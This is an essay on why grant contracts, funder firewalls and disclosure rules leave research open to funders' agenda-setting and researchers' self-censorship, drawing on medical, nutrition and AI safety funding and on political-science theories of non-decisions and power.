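# Why contracts, firewalls and disclosure do not make research independent of its funders' agenda or of researchers' self-censorship

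## What independence safeguards cover and what they leave open

Academics usually use "research independence" to mean that the people who pay for a study do not decide what it finds. Universities, journals and funders protect it with three kinds of formal safeguards: contract terms that secure the researcher's right to publish, firewalls that keep the funder out of scientific decisions, and rules on disclosing who paid and who has a stake in the result. Medicine has developed these rules furthest, because the companies that make drugs and devices also pay for much of the research on them. AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, has borrowed some of these rules, and some of its funding also comes from the companies whose products it studies. "Funder" here includes philanthropists and governments as well as companies, because a foundation or ministry also chooses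 what to pay for and may decline to pay again.

Suppose a cloud-computing company advertises grants for research on detecting intruders in computer networks, and a university computer scientist wins one. The agreement gives the scientist full rights to publish. Nobody from the company contacts the scientist during the year, and the finished paper names the company as its funder. All three safeguards have worked. The company still chose the topic, and the scientist, who pays a doctoral student out of the grant, hopes to win another next year.

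This scientist is imaginary, but Amazon makes grants on similar terms. Its research awards are unrestricted gifts to the researcher's institution, according to Boston University's *Funding Opportunity* notice for spring 2025. Amazon keeps no intellectual property, encourages recipients to publish, and supports research areas "relevant to Amazon". Under its *AI for Information Security call for proposals*, awards last one year and average no more than $80,000 in cash and $20,000 in cloud credits, and recipients should acknowledge the support where reasonable. Even for a broad call named "Think Big", Amazon advised applicants to look through the topics of earlier calls to understand the company's interests, according to guidance from the University of Washington (2025). None of this is improper, because a company may spend its research money on what it finds useful, and applicants would waste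 their time if they had to guess what that was.

### The stages of a funded project

A research project begins long before anyone signs an agreement. A funder first chooses a question or field to fund and writes a call for proposals, and researchers adapt their ideas to fit it. Reviewers or the funder's staff then select some of the proposals. The successful applicant settles the design only after this selection, then carries out the study and publishes it. The same person is often writing the next application before the results are out.

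Scholars of industry influence have drawn up similar lists. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* (Akl and Khamis, 2019) counts nine steps at which companies can affect health research, from setting priorities among questions to doctors' adoption of findings. In a talk included in the National Academies' *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research* (2023), Lisa Bero, who studies research integrity at the University of Colorado, described a "cycle of bias" with four points of entry: the agenda, the methods, the conduct of the study and its publication. Both lists start with the choice of question, so the idea that influence begins early is not new. But both cover the stages of a study and leave out two stages of the grant, selection for funding and the next application, which matter a good deal to researchers who live on grants.

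### What each safeguard does

Contracts protect researchers through terms in the grant agreement that give them control over data, analysis and publication. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) sets a common standard. Its *Disclosure of Financial and Non-Financial Relationships and Activities, and Conflicts of Interest* tells authors to avoid agreements that interfere with their access to all of the study's data, or with their freedom to analyse it and to publish when and where they choose. This applies to both non-profit and commercial sponsors.

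Research agreements do not always protect a study from its funder. *Always read the small print* (Steele, Ruskin and colleagues, 2019) examined five agreements between Coca-Cola and public institutions in the United States and Canada. The agreements were among 87,013 pages that a campaign group, co-directed by one of the paper's authors, had obtained through freedom-of-information requests. Coca-Cola did not run the studies day to day, and researchers could generally reject its comments on their drafts, but the company could end a study early without giving a reason. An agreement covering work at the University of South Carolina required only fifteen days' written notice. Another, with a Louisiana laboratory, required the researchers to stop work when they received such notice and hand over whatever they had, finished or not.

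Steele and colleagues found no evidence that Coca-Cola had used these clauses to suppress an unwelcome result. They were concerned that a researcher who knows the sponsor can end the agreement may write more cautiously, which they called a possible "chilling effect". They also found that researchers have some bargaining power. John Sievenpiper of the University of Toronto objected to a clause that would have let the company approve or reject any communication about the grant, and Coca-Cola agreed instead to a promise of good-faith consultation. Researchers who ask can therefore get better contracts, and a good one can remove the sponsor's power to terminate at will. But the topic is already fixed by the time both sides sign even the best contract, and an ordinary grant agreement gives nobody a right to a second grant.

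A firewall is an intermediary or a rule that keeps the funder out of decisions about design, conduct and publication. Stronger versions also keep the funder out of selection. A firewall that depends on one organisation lasts only as long as that organisation does, as the AI Safety Fund illustrates. Four frontier labs (companies that develop the most capable AI models), Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, set up the fund in October 2023 with several philanthropic partners and more than $10 million. An outside body, the Meridian Institute, ran it at first. Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and since then the Frontier Model Forum, whose founding members are the same four companies, has managed the money directly, according to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page.

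The fund's calls for proposals also show that a firewall takes effect only after the subjects have been set. In December 2025 the fund announced 11 grants, worth more than $5 million in total, which reviewers had picked from over 100 proposals. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists the subjects of the calls as biosecurity, cybersecurity, synthetic content and the evaluation of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some autonomy. These are serious subjects, and the grantees include universities and independent research groups, but even an impartial panel can choose only among the proposals that a call brings in.

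Philip Morris International launched the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World in 2017, pledged it nearly a billion dollars, and set its field of research in the pledge agreement. *Document analysis of the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World's scientific outputs* (Legg, Clift and Gilmore, 2023) compares two versions of that agreement. The 2018 version described the foundation as "free from influence" by the company, yet it tied the money to "tobacco harm reduction" rather than tobacco control more broadly. Harm reduction research centres on products such as e-cigarettes and heated tobacco. In 2020 the wording changed to "free from improper influence". The research the foundation funded stayed within the agreed field. Firewalls sometimes fail outright, as one did in an alcohol trial that the US National Institutes of Health stopped in 2018, but this foundation could have kept the company out of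 every later decision and still have worked on the subject the company chose.

Disclosure lets readers take payments and interests into account when they judge the work, but unlike contracts and firewalls, it does not restrict what anyone does. Under the ICMJE rules, a paper must name its sponsors, state any restrictions on submitting the work for publication, and explain what part the sponsors played, if any, in designing the study, collecting, analysing and interpreting the data, and writing the report. A sponsor that chose the question and then stayed away can truthfully be listed as having had no role in the study's design, data or writing. Authors must also declare their existing relationships, but a form cannot easily capture a hope of future money.

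Disclosures can also mislead about the stages they do cover. Publications from a Coca-Cola study at South Carolina described an "unrestricted research grant", although the university's research compliance official had written in an email that the work was not unrestricted. *Is Meat Industry Affiliation Associated With Study Conclusion in Nutrition Research?* (Teimouri, Sievert and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 500 studies of the health effects of eating meat. Of the 63 that declared meat-industry funding, 33 declared a conflict of interest and only three declared that the sponsor had an active role in design or analysis. Yet 47 of the 63 reached conclusions favourable to meat, against 38 of the 367 studies without industry funding. Readers cannot tell from the disclosures whether sponsors took part more often than declared or whether the favourable conclusions came about without their taking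 part. Bero thinks disclosure makes bias easier to study but does not eliminate it.

The table sets the stages against the safeguards, on the assumption that everyone follows the rules.

| Stage | Contract protection | Firewall | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of question | No | No | No |
| Call for proposals | No | Sometimes, within the funder's chosen field | No |
| Selection | No | Yes, if the intermediary picks the grantees | No |
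| Design | Yes | Yes | After the fact |
| Conduct | Yes, unless the funder may end the study at will | Yes | After the fact |
| Publication | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Next application | No | Only while the funder keeps paying the intermediary | No |

The bottom row is easy to overlook because the first agreement has often ended by then. For *The ‘snowball effect’*, Mitchell and McCambridge (2021) interviewed seven alcohol researchers who had taken industry money early in their careers, at various times between about 1970 and 2010. All seven said that the funders had not interfered with a grant after awarding it, and most had had little contact with them. But the early money led to more grants, some through personal connections instead of open calls, and five of the seven accepted invitations to advise industry bodies. Seven people's memories are thin evidence, and they establish only that the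 relationship outlasted the contract. It is harder to learn from interviews whether anyone self-censored to preserve that relationship. Several of the researchers also worried about colleagues who disapproved of the funding, so they were not thinking only of the funder's reaction.

### Agenda-setting and anticipatory self-censorship

The empty cells at the top of the table correspond to agenda-setting, which is influence over the questions researchers study rather than the answers they reach. *Developing and evaluating an educational intervention on conflicts of interest* gives an example from the sugar industry's internal documents of 1959 to 1971. The industry funded research into a tooth decay vaccine and enzymes that break up dental plaque, which diverted attention from measures to reduce sugar consumption. This could have happened even if the scientists had done the work flawlessly and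 published every result. Political scientists call it a non-decision when power keeps an issue from coming up for decision.

Researchers disagree about how far funders move whole fields in this way. *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* notes that some empirical studies have found that industry ties tilt academic agendas towards private needs, while others have found no significant tilt. It also warns that much of this work relies on the reports of researchers, who may not notice what has shaped their choices. A scientist who has only ever seen funding calls on four subjects may sincerely report having chosen freely among them.

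Anticipatory self-censorship means dropping, softening or never starting work because of how someone with power over one's future might react, though nobody has asked for it. The computer scientist with the cloud company's grant might plan to test several commercial products, notice that the funder's own product is likely to do badly, and leave it out. No clause forbids the test, and nobody at the company knows it was considered. The behaviour is hard to count because the motive need not be conscious and can be difficult to distinguish from ordinary prudence about which projects are likely to win support. It can happen at any stage, even where the contract leaves the researcher entirely free, because the researcher is worried about the next application.

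Both differ from suppression, in which a funder or employer blocks work that already exists. Bero described a group of trials of the drug gabapentin that had statistically insignificant results and never appeared in journals, while trials of the same drug with significant results did. Both also differ from spin, which means presenting results as more favourable than they are, and from fraud, which means fabricating or falsifying data. *The Science for Profit Model* (Legg, Hatchard and Gilmore, 2021) separates some of these in its catalogue of corporate strategies, listing paying for "safe" research separately from controlling a study's design and from suppressing publication. Somebody has to block a paper to suppress it or alter data to commit fraud, so a rule can forbid the act and an investigator can look for a record of it, but a study that nobody proposed usually leaves no record.

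The funding effect is the statistical tendency of sponsored studies to reach conclusions that favour the sponsor. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a review of 75 papers, found that company-sponsored studies of drugs and devices were 1.27 times as likely as others to report favourable results on efficacy and 1.34 times as likely to draw favourable conclusions. Standard checks on study methods did not explain the difference. Because the measure compares only the answers of studies that exist, a field could show no funding effect and still study only the questions that suit its sponsors.

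People who agree on what these safeguards leave open still disagree about what to do. Some hold that contracts, firewalls and disclosure are enough, because a funder can choose a question without determining the answer. Others reply that funders' power comes mainly from setting the agenda, because unfunded questions go unanswered. Some reformers want to take the choice of topics away from any funder with an interest in the results. Others doubt that funders are the main cause of self-censorship, because researchers also fear colleagues, employers, politicians and the public.

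## The case that contracts, firewalls and disclosure are enough

Defenders of industry funding argue that existing rules already forbid the most damaging conduct, and that tighter ones would prevent useful research without making the rest more reliable. Lisa Rosenbaum, a cardiologist and national correspondent for the *New England Journal of Medicine*, made this case in three essays there in 2015. In one of them, *Reconnecting the Dots*, she accepted that some dealings between doctors and companies may compromise scientific integrity, but wanted people to weigh them calmly against the benefits that other dealings had brought. Thomas Stossel of Harvard Medical School had been blunter in *Overregulation of conflicts hinders medical progress* (2007).

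For nutrition research, Rowe, Alexander and colleagues (2009) proposed eight principles for industry-sponsored studies in their paper *Funding food science and nutrition research*. They wrote for the North American branch of the International Life Sciences Institute, whose industry members pay for most of its programmes. Five of the sixteen authors gave a food or drinks company as their affiliation, and ten companies supported the work with grants. Stossel reported ownership interests in two companies, consulting fees from Merck and honoraria from Pfizer. These declared interests do not make their arguments wrong.

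### Suppression, spin and the choice of topic

Defenders can point out that the worst known harms came from results that were false or left out. In 2000 the *New England Journal* published an article on the painkiller Vioxx by researchers who all had financial ties to its manufacturer, Merck. The article reported fewer gastrointestinal side effects than with a rival drug. In 2005 the journal's editors stated that it had left out three Vioxx patients who had heart attacks. Tens of millions of people were taking the drug, and *The New Republic* estimated in 2015 that the added risk had probably caused tens of thousands of heart attacks.

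Rules can govern this kind of conduct. Like the ICMJE's standard, the food principles protect access to data and control of the analysis. They also leave study design to the scientists and forbid tying payment to the result. A written agreement, signed before work starts, obliges the investigators to try to publish within a set time. If everyone adopted the principles, Rowe and colleagues argue, there would be "virtually no reason to quarrel with a research conclusion" except on scientific grounds. The United States has also had a law on reporting clinical trials since 2007, and a rule clarifying it took effect in 2017. HemOnc Today's *Unpublished clinical trial results a violation of the covenant with participants* (2020) described a continuing problem with compliance, with both companies and universities leaving trials unpublished. Still, an outsider can notice that a registered trial has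 no results and ask for them.

The principles come closer than most contracts to addressing the choice of topic, because the first requires sponsored research to "answer the appropriate questions". None of the eight specifies who decides which questions are appropriate, and in practice the company decides by choosing what to pay for. Rowe and colleagues rely on that choice to explain why sponsored studies so often favour the sponsor. They write that companies frequently approach a university only after preliminary experiments have shown that an idea works, which makes a positive result more likely. This may well be true, and it would clear many researchers of bias, but it would also mean that part of the favourable record comes from the sponsor's selection of questions.

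Defenders can reply that every funder chooses what to fund. A cancer charity pays for cancer research, and nobody calls it corrupt. Rowe and colleagues hold that any funding, public or private, can bias behaviour, and they list many other sources of bias, including a researcher's earlier work, political views, desire for fame and fear of losing a job. In *Understanding Bias*, Rosenbaum (2015) suspected that critics focus on industry payments because dollars are easy to count, and that they overlook equally powerful motives.

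*Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest* (Bero and Grundy, 2016) gives the best answer to this. A scientist who wants to be famous can pursue fame on either side of a dispute, so the ambitions of many scientists need not all bias the evidence in the same direction. A sponsor's interest consistently favours the sponsor, and its money can influence many researchers at once. Researchers can also sell shares or decline a grant, but they cannot get rid of their disciplinary training. These distinctions justify treating commercial money differently from personal conviction, but they do not make choosing a topic an offence. A large foundation with settled aims can also push a whole field in one direction. Rowe and colleagues mention in a footnote that public health researchers had complained about the influence of a single foundation. So the defenders are right that nobody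 need have done anything wrong, but a field can still become lopsided.

### Whether somebody else pays for the rest

The defence must therefore also claim that a sponsor's choice of topic distorts a field only if nobody else funds what the sponsor leaves out. If drug companies pay for trials of new drugs and public agencies pay for studies of exercise, surgery and drugs whose patents have expired, doctors may have evidence on all of them.

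In American medicine this is at least plausible. Industry supplied 57 per cent of the $94 billion spent on biomedical research in 2003, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder, supplied 28 per cent, according to Reason's *Is Industry-Funded Science Killing You?*. The NIH's share was about $26 billion. Food research received far less federal money. Rowe and colleagues put federal funding for agricultural, food and nutrition research at about $1.8 billion a year, most of it for agricultural production, and noted an estimate that industry had funded 60 to 65 per cent of weight-loss trials lasting a year or more. They wrote that most of the research food companies support "would not be done" without those companies.

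They meant this as a reason to accept the companies' money, but it also gives less reason to expect that others will study the remaining questions. Where public money is scarce, it is harder to replace industry funding and harder to fund the studies that companies don't want to pay for.

Having many funders is not enough either, because they may share the same interest. Ten soft-drink companies compete for customers, but they all have the same stake in whether sugary drinks cause obesity, so on that question they amount to a single funder. A field needs at least one funder with enough money and no reason to avoid the question, and researchers must be able to take that funder's money without losing the support they already have. *Scientific autonomy in the structural bubble*, a theoretical paper from 2026, argues that projects that do not fit the dominant funders' priorities are less likely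 to begin at all, whatever happens later at publication. The balance between funders can also shift. In the fifteen years before 2021, federal funding of American university research declined while industry funding grew. The defence may therefore hold for heart disease and fail for nutrition, and in a young field such as AI safety it depends on how many funders there are and whether their interests differ.

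### What it costs to refuse the money

Stossel recalled that when he was a hospital trainee, almost forty years earlier, heart attack patients lay on the wards for a month. He credited the improvement since then entirely to technologies that private companies had developed with the help of entrepreneurial doctors and scientists. He thought restrictions now threatened these partnerships. He wrote that Harvard's limits on researchers' ownership of their inventions had kept companies from licensing the medical school's technologies, and that a ban on consulting by the NIH's own scientists had left companies short of expert advice.

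Rosenbaum added that companies seek out the best researchers, so barring people with industry ties from advisory panels excludes many of those who know most. In an interview for IRB Advisor's *The doc who kicked the hornets nest*, she said she had wanted to accept an offer to work with industry but turned it down because she would have lost credibility as a writer. This is close to anticipatory self-censorship, except that she feared the judgment of her profession and her readers rather than a funder's.

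Steinbrook, Kassirer and Angell (2015), three former senior editors of the same journal, were unconvinced. In *Justifying conflicts of interest in medical journals*, they called the supposed harms of conflict-of-interest rules "fanciful and data-free". Kassirer and Angell had each run the journal under a policy that barred people with a financial interest in a product from writing editorials or reviews about it, and had nearly always found outstanding authors who had no such interest. All three nevertheless accepted that collaboration with companies can speed medical progress. They objected mainly to speaking fees, gifts, ghost-written reviews and vague consulting arrangements, and were willing to keep research support, so the two sides are closer on grants than their language suggests.

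Roy Poses of Brown University told CMAJ, the Canadian Medical Association's journal, that medicine's reliance on industry was "not inevitable, but created by political decisions". A government could in principle replace industry's money, but that would not help a researcher whose grant runs out next year.

The defenders have a real point, but they have not measured how many drugs a ban on consulting would prevent. Showing that partnerships produced good drugs does not establish that number. Their argument also gives some support to the other side. A drug that nobody developed because researchers shunned a company leaves as little trace as a study that nobody proposed because no company wanted it, so people who take the first loss seriously cannot dismiss the second merely because it is hard to document.

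### Judging the method or the motive

"Trust comes from a track record, not from who pays you", Stossel wrote, and he wanted institutions to judge what researchers say and do. The best evidence that readers fail to do this comes from an experiment in which Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues gave physicians reports on clinical trials of fictitious drugs. The data and methods were the same, but only some reports named an industry funder. The physicians rated the trials as less rigorous when they believed industry had paid.

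Rosenbaum took this as evidence of prejudice. Christopher Robertson, one of Kesselheim's co-authors, did not share that conclusion. In *The Empire Strikes Back on Conflicts of Interest (COI) in Medicine* (2015), he described the essays as part of an "artillery barrage" against the idea that conflicts of interest matter. There is good reason to resist Rosenbaum's reading, because standard checks on methods did not explain the funding effect in Cochrane's review. A physician who looked only at the methods section would therefore miss something, and it may be sensible to discount a study somewhat because of its funder. Steinbrook and colleagues likewise argue that the rules do not assume most researchers are for sale, and are needed because editors and readers cannot tell which ones the money has influenced.

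### What disclosure can and cannot correct

Disclosure leaves that judgment to the reader. Someone who knows that a drug's maker paid for a trial can check whether the comparison drug was given at a fair dose, treat a large effect with caution, or wait for an unconnected group to repeat the work. According to Cain's doctoral dissertation on disclosure, *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, this works only if readers can estimate how far the conflict has influenced what they are told and correct for it. The disclosure must also do no harm of its own.

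*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) reports an experiment suggesting that these conditions often fail. Participants estimated the value of jars of coins with help from an adviser, who knew only a broad range of plausible values. Advisers with a conflict of interest earned more when the estimator guessed too high, and the experiment compared estimators who knew this with estimators who did not. Advisers exaggerated more when the conflict was disclosed, and estimators who knew about it still discounted the advice too little. If disclosure leads an adviser to add four dollars to the suggested figure and the estimator to subtract only two, the estimate ends up two dollars higher than it would have been without disclosure.

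The researchers proposed two explanations, which *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) examined in further studies. Advisers may feel entitled to be less careful because the listener has been warned, and they may exaggerate their advice because they expect the listener to discount it. Later work with Sunita Sah found that people who learn of an adviser's conflict of interest trust the advice less but can feel more pressure to follow it, because refusing would look like an accusation. The pressure eases when they can refuse in private.

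Other experimenters have found that disclosure helps. Koch and Schmidt saw less bias when advisers could build a reputation and listeners got feedback, Church and Kuang when listeners could punish bad advice, and Sah when advisers were under a professional norm of putting clients first. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reply that these experiments made lying unrealistically easy to detect. Koch and Schmidt's advisers, for example, knew the true value to within a very narrow range, so anything outside it was plainly a lie. Cain is defending his own earlier work, but the distinction between easily detected and hard-to-detect bias is useful for research. Scientists have reputations, and a fabricated measurement may fail to replicate. But choosing a convenient comparison or a flattering outcome is usually defensible, so disclosure probably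 restrains those choices less. Journal articles also differ from the coin-jar experiments in having many readers who can compare them with other work.

These findings weaken some defenders' positions more than others. Stossel thought existing disclosure was sufficient and wanted practitioners to get more credit for their ability to weigh information. Rowe and colleagues called disclosure essential but "no longer a sufficient" safeguard. Most of their principles therefore concern control over the study, so evidence that disclosure works badly does little to weaken their position.

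Evidence on disclosure outside the laboratory is not encouraging either. Graham and colleagues (2025), in *Research on policy mechanisms to address funding bias and conflicts of interest*, reviewed 81 papers on conflict-of-interest rules in drug and device research. Nearly all journals had a disclosure policy for authors, with a median of 97 per cent across surveys, but compliance was much lower. In the median analysis, only 33.4 per cent of journal articles carried the required statement, against 80 per cent of conference presentations, although the figures for articles ranged from 1.4 to 100 per cent. The statements were often incomplete. Among doctors who had received at least $1 million from a single maker of orthopaedic devices and later published in the field, 15 per cent consistently named the company.

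Better forms can increase disclosure. When a German medical journal adopted the ICMJE's rules, more of its authors reported conflicts, compared with journals that kept their old forms. It is less clear whether readers use the information. In a survey, American obstetricians and gynaecologists said that clinicians should discount claims from researchers with conflicts, but they did not do so in a randomised simulation. A trial with French general practitioners found no effect on their confidence in a study's conclusions. Both results differ from Kesselheim's, so physicians evidently discount such claims in some settings but not others.

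Graham and colleagues conclude that disclosure is not particularly effective at reducing bias. They found little or no research on any other kind of rule, so their review cannot show whether contracts and firewalls work. In 2007 Stossel complained that nobody had shown that stricter institutions have less misconduct, and most of the studies that might answer him still don't exist.

Even perfect disclosure only helps readers judge studies that somebody has carried out. If ten honest trials tested exercise as a treatment for obesity, and each named the soft-drink company that paid for it, a careful reader could discount the reported benefit of exercise but would still have no estimate of what would happen if people drank less sugar.

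## The case that power lies in keeping questions from being asked

In the 1960s, political scientists disagreed about how to find out who held power in American cities. Some counted who won when a city made a decision. Others replied that the most powerful people might seldom need to win, because nobody would raise a question that threatened them. *Science Studies and Activism* (Woodhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2002) applied this argument to research, urging scholars of science to study the projects nobody began and the topics nobody funded, as well as open controversies.

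### Who wins the open decisions

In 1958 the political scientist Robert Dahl complained that writers who believed in an American ruling elite had never checked the idea against particular decisions. He proposed a test in which an investigator must specify who belongs to the supposed elite, collect a fair sample of important decisions on which the elite and other groups disagreed, and see whether the elite regularly got its way. The political theorist Steven Lukes (2005) recounts this test and the long argument that followed in *Power*. The core of the book is an essay he first published in 1974, as one of Dahl's critics.

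Dahl then studied decisions on urban redevelopment, schools and party nominations in New Haven, Connecticut. For each decision, he recorded who had proposed the winning option, who had vetoed someone else's proposal, and who had made a proposal that lost. Different people prevailed in different areas, so he concluded that no single elite ran the city. He also thought any dissatisfied group could find a politician to speak for it, because politicians have to think about the next election.

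Lukes thinks this method misses a great deal, but he accepts that it is not rigged. In a city where one group won everything, it would have shown that an elite existed. The method is also easy to apply to research funding. Suppose a soft-drink company invites proposals on obesity, a nutritionist proposes a trial in which people give up sugary drinks, and the company rejects it. The two sides wanted different things and the company won. Anyone with access to the application files could count how often this happened and check whether proposals on exercise did better.

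### Questions that never reach a decision

Bachrach and Baratz answered Dahl in "Two Faces of Power" (1962). They agreed that people exercise power by winning decisions, but argued that people also exercise it by confining decisions to safe subjects. They developed the idea in "Decisions and Nondecisions" (1963). In a non-decision, a community's values, accepted procedures, power relations or instruments of force keep a grievance from becoming an issue that anybody has to decide. This differs from deciding to do nothing. A council that votes down a smoke ordinance has made a decision, which Dahl would have counted, but he would have had nothing to count if nobody had proposed the ordinance.

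Their example came from a study of a small town given the pseudonym Springdale. The town's school administrators had grievances but kept them to themselves because they knew that rural values dominated the town, that it settled every issue by unanimous vote, and that few of its leaders were professionals. Nobody else had made a decision about these grievances, so someone who counted wins and losses in Springdale would have found a town in agreement.

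A call for proposals can have the same effect. The soft-drink company might invite work on exercise, sleep and school sports without mentioning sugar. The nutritionist finds nothing to apply for and submits no proposal. The company's files contain no rejected proposal about sugar, so on a count like Dahl's the company looks more open than if it had invited proposals on sugar and rejected them all.

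Somebody at the company may have removed sugar from the list, or nobody may have thought to include it. Bachrach and Baratz allowed for both, since they thought leaders could sustain a bias "indirectly and unconsciously". According to Lukes, they redefined non-decisions in a 1970 book as decisions that thwart a challenge. That definition gives an investigator something to look for, but it fits poorly with a company where nobody thought about sugar.

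### Anticipated reactions

The Springdale administrators kept quiet because of what they expected the town's leaders to do. Carl Friedrich had earlier named this kind of influence the "rule of anticipated reactions", and he devoted a chapter to it in *Man and His Government* (1963). People adjust to what they expect a powerful actor to do, so the actor may never have to do it. Anticipatory self-censorship is one example.

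The rule can also make people look more powerful than they are. Bachrach and Baratz give the example of a president who sends Congress only the bills that most members will like. Every bill passes, but this does not show that the president has power over Congress. A foundation whose calls attract hundreds of applicants may likewise have written them around what researchers already wanted to do. A close match between calls and proposals therefore does not show whether the researchers adapted to the foundation or the foundation to the researchers.

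In a footnote they add the case of people who misjudge what the powerful want. The nutritionist might drop the sugar trial to please a company that would gladly have paid for it. Nobody runs the trial, and the company can truthfully say it never discouraged anyone. It is doubtful whether this counts as power under their own definition, which requires that people comply because they fear losing something and know clearly what the other side expects. Scientists who guess at a funder's wishes often have no clear message from the funder. They may also be unsure of their own motives, like the young man in another of the paper's examples, who cannot tell whether he obeys his rich uncle because he admires wealth or because he wants the inheritance.

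### Gary and East Chicago

Matthew Crenson studied this kind of silence in *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971), which asked why many American cities had failed to make a political issue of their dirty air. As Lukes recounts the study, Crenson first showed that neither the level of pollution nor the social make-up of the population could fully explain why cities treated the issue differently. He then compared Gary and East Chicago, two neighbouring steel cities in Indiana, because they were equally polluted and had similar populations. East Chicago acted to clean its air in 1949, but Gary did not do so until 1962.

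Crenson thought two differences between the cities were important. U.S. Steel had built Gary, dominated it and made it prosperous, while East Chicago had several steel companies. Gary also had a strong party organisation, and East Chicago had none when it passed its ordinance.

Crenson inferred that for a long time U.S. Steel's reputation for power alone kept people in Gary from raising the issue of air pollution. When campaigners did raise it, the company avoided taking a position. One of them remembered executives who would nod, agree that air pollution was terrible and then do nothing. "If only there had been a fight," he said, "then something might have been accomplished!" The issue finally reached the city's agenda largely because the state or federal government might step in. Crenson argued that even then the company influenced the content of the ordinance, though it seldom intervened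 in the discussions.

Comparing two cities cannot separate the effect of the company from the effect of the party or of any other difference between them. Crenson therefore used interviews with political leaders in 51 cities. Air pollution tended not to become a prominent issue where industry had a reputation for power, and it was also less likely to become one where industry said nothing about it. Strong parties generally held the issue back too, but they helped it where industry had a strong reputation for power, because party leaders then had a reason to bargain with industry. If that was true in Gary, its party organisation is less likely to have caused the delay, and U.S. Steel is more likely to have done so.

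Two of his other findings bear on research. Dirty air got less attention where business development was a local concern, so one issue could crowd out another without anyone opposing it. A few companies bore the cost of cleaner air, while its benefits were spread thinly over everyone else, who had less reason to organise. Similarly, a trial of giving up sugary drinks could cost the drinks companies a good deal and help millions of people slightly, but none of those people has much reason to pay for it.

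The Gary story is weakest on employment. Lukes thinks it plain that residents would rather not have been poisoned, but he assumes that pollution control would not have cost them their jobs. Officials in the area were not always so sure. In 1969 Carl Weigand, an acting chief of air pollution control who dealt with a smelter in nearby Hammond and Whiting, said that sometimes a company had only to call a councilman and mention moving, and officials would leave the pollution rules unenforced (quoted in Indiana History Blog, *The Politics of Pollution in "The Region"*, 2018). His account makes Crenson's mechanism more believable, although such a call is already a small threat and so goes beyond reputation. It also suggests that some residents who kept quiet may have cared more about their wages than about the smoke.

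### Coming to want what suits the powerful

The residents of Gary had a complaint that an investigator could discover by asking. Bachrach and Baratz would speak of a non-decision only where people had such a complaint, open or hidden. They wrote in their 1970 book that if everyone seemed content, a political analyst could not tell whether the consensus was genuine, and perhaps only a philosopher could take the problem further. Lukes thought they had stopped too early, because in his view the most effective use of power prevents people from having the complaint at all. It shapes what they see and want until they accept their position as natural or cannot imagine another. He called this the third dimension of power, the first two being winning open decisions and keeping issues from being decided. Institutions and habits can produce it without anyone intending it.

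A nutritionist might want to study sugar as a student, but her supervisor's grants pay for work on exercise. So she learns to measure fitness, makes her friends at fitness conferences and publishes in fitness journals. Ten years later she says, sincerely, that sugar no longer interests her. If she were surveyed about what she had held back for fear of a funder, she would have nothing to report.

The nutritionist's career could also have an innocent explanation. People grow interested in what they are good at, and she may have learned that trials of diet are hard to run well. To distinguish this from the effect of the funder's power, Lukes needs some idea of her real interests, by which he means what she would choose if she were free of that power. By 2005 he had recognized that his 1974 essay treated each person as having a single set of interests, when people have many that conflict, and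 overlooked the fact that the powerful can serve other people's interests as well as harm them. The exercise grants, for example, gave the nutritionist a salary and a respectable career.

Research also differs from Gary in who is harmed. In Gary, the people who kept quiet about the smoke were also breathing it. A scientist who loses interest in studying sugar may do very well, while the harm falls on people who drink too much of it. Lukes's 1974 definition, under which power works against the interests of the person it affects, therefore fits the public better than the scientist. A critic who wants to use it has to argue that the funder affects the public by influencing what scientists find interesting, and each step needs evidence.

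### Why a contract reaches only the open decision

A contract binds named parties to do or not do things they can describe in advance, and rejecting a proposal is one of them. An ordinary grant agreement is signed too late to help a nutritionist whose proposal a company has rejected, but the company could agree beforehand to have an outside panel judge all proposals by published criteria and give written reasons. If the company then overruled the panel, it would break that agreement, and the breach could be tied to a particular proposal and date.

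The company could also sign an agreement to include sugar in its next call. But somebody would first have to think of the topic and ask for it, and the company would then have to decide openly whether to include it. Parties cannot write a clause about a question that none of them has raised. They could let someone else write the call, but that would transfer the power to set the agenda to someone who might not think of every question either. Nor can a clause oblige a researcher who has lost interest in sugar to be curious about it, and nobody could tell when she had breached it.

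### Can anyone observe a question that nobody asked?

Nelson Polsby and Raymond Wolfinger, who defended Dahl's approach, thought this line of argument could not be tested. Polsby wrote that for every event that happens, an infinity of alternatives do not, and someone has to choose which of them matter. He was willing to count outcomes that many people in a town wanted and failed to get, but he thought Dahl's method had a fair chance of finding those outcomes if people had pursued them. He objected to outsiders picking the missing outcomes themselves, because they would find whatever they expected. Wolfinger added that when people fail to act as a theory of their interests predicts, either someone has exercised power over them or the theory is wrong, and their inaction does not show which.

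The objection is serious for critics of research funding. Scientists leave almost every possible study undone, usually because it would be dull, too expensive or impossible. Woodhouse and colleagues, who sympathize with activists and call neglected work of social value "undone science", concede that nobody has a formula for the right balance of research. Critics can therefore never conclusively prove an imbalance.

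In an early answer, Bachrach and Baratz granted that a non-decision is invisible, but said that an investigator can observe the grievance and the rules and values that keep people from voicing it. In Springdale, an investigator could ask the administrators what troubled them and find out how the town voted. They thought investigators could infer intentions from conduct, as courts regularly do. This approach relies on people knowing they have a complaint, so it does not help with the nutritionist who has stopped caring.

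Lukes replied that something may exist even if it is hard to demonstrate, and that every claim about power, including Dahl's, depends on what would have happened otherwise. Without an open conflict to show what the losing side would have done, the investigator has to find other grounds for a claim about that, and must also identify how the powerful party prevented it. But Lukes thought that cigarette companies did not exercise power over smokers' lives before anyone supposed that smoking was harmful. By the same reasoning, critics cannot blame a funder for leaving out a question that it had no means of knowing about.

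Crenson's comparison shows one way to find those grounds. East Chicago's ordinance showed that a steel city of that time could act on smoke, so Gary's delay was not just something an outsider had imagined. In research, one could compare nutrition departments that depend on drinks companies with departments of similar size and skill that do not. If only the independent ones study sugar, the topic can evidently be studied and some nutritionists want to study it. The comparison would still be imperfect, because scientists who care about sugar may choose to work where nobody objects.

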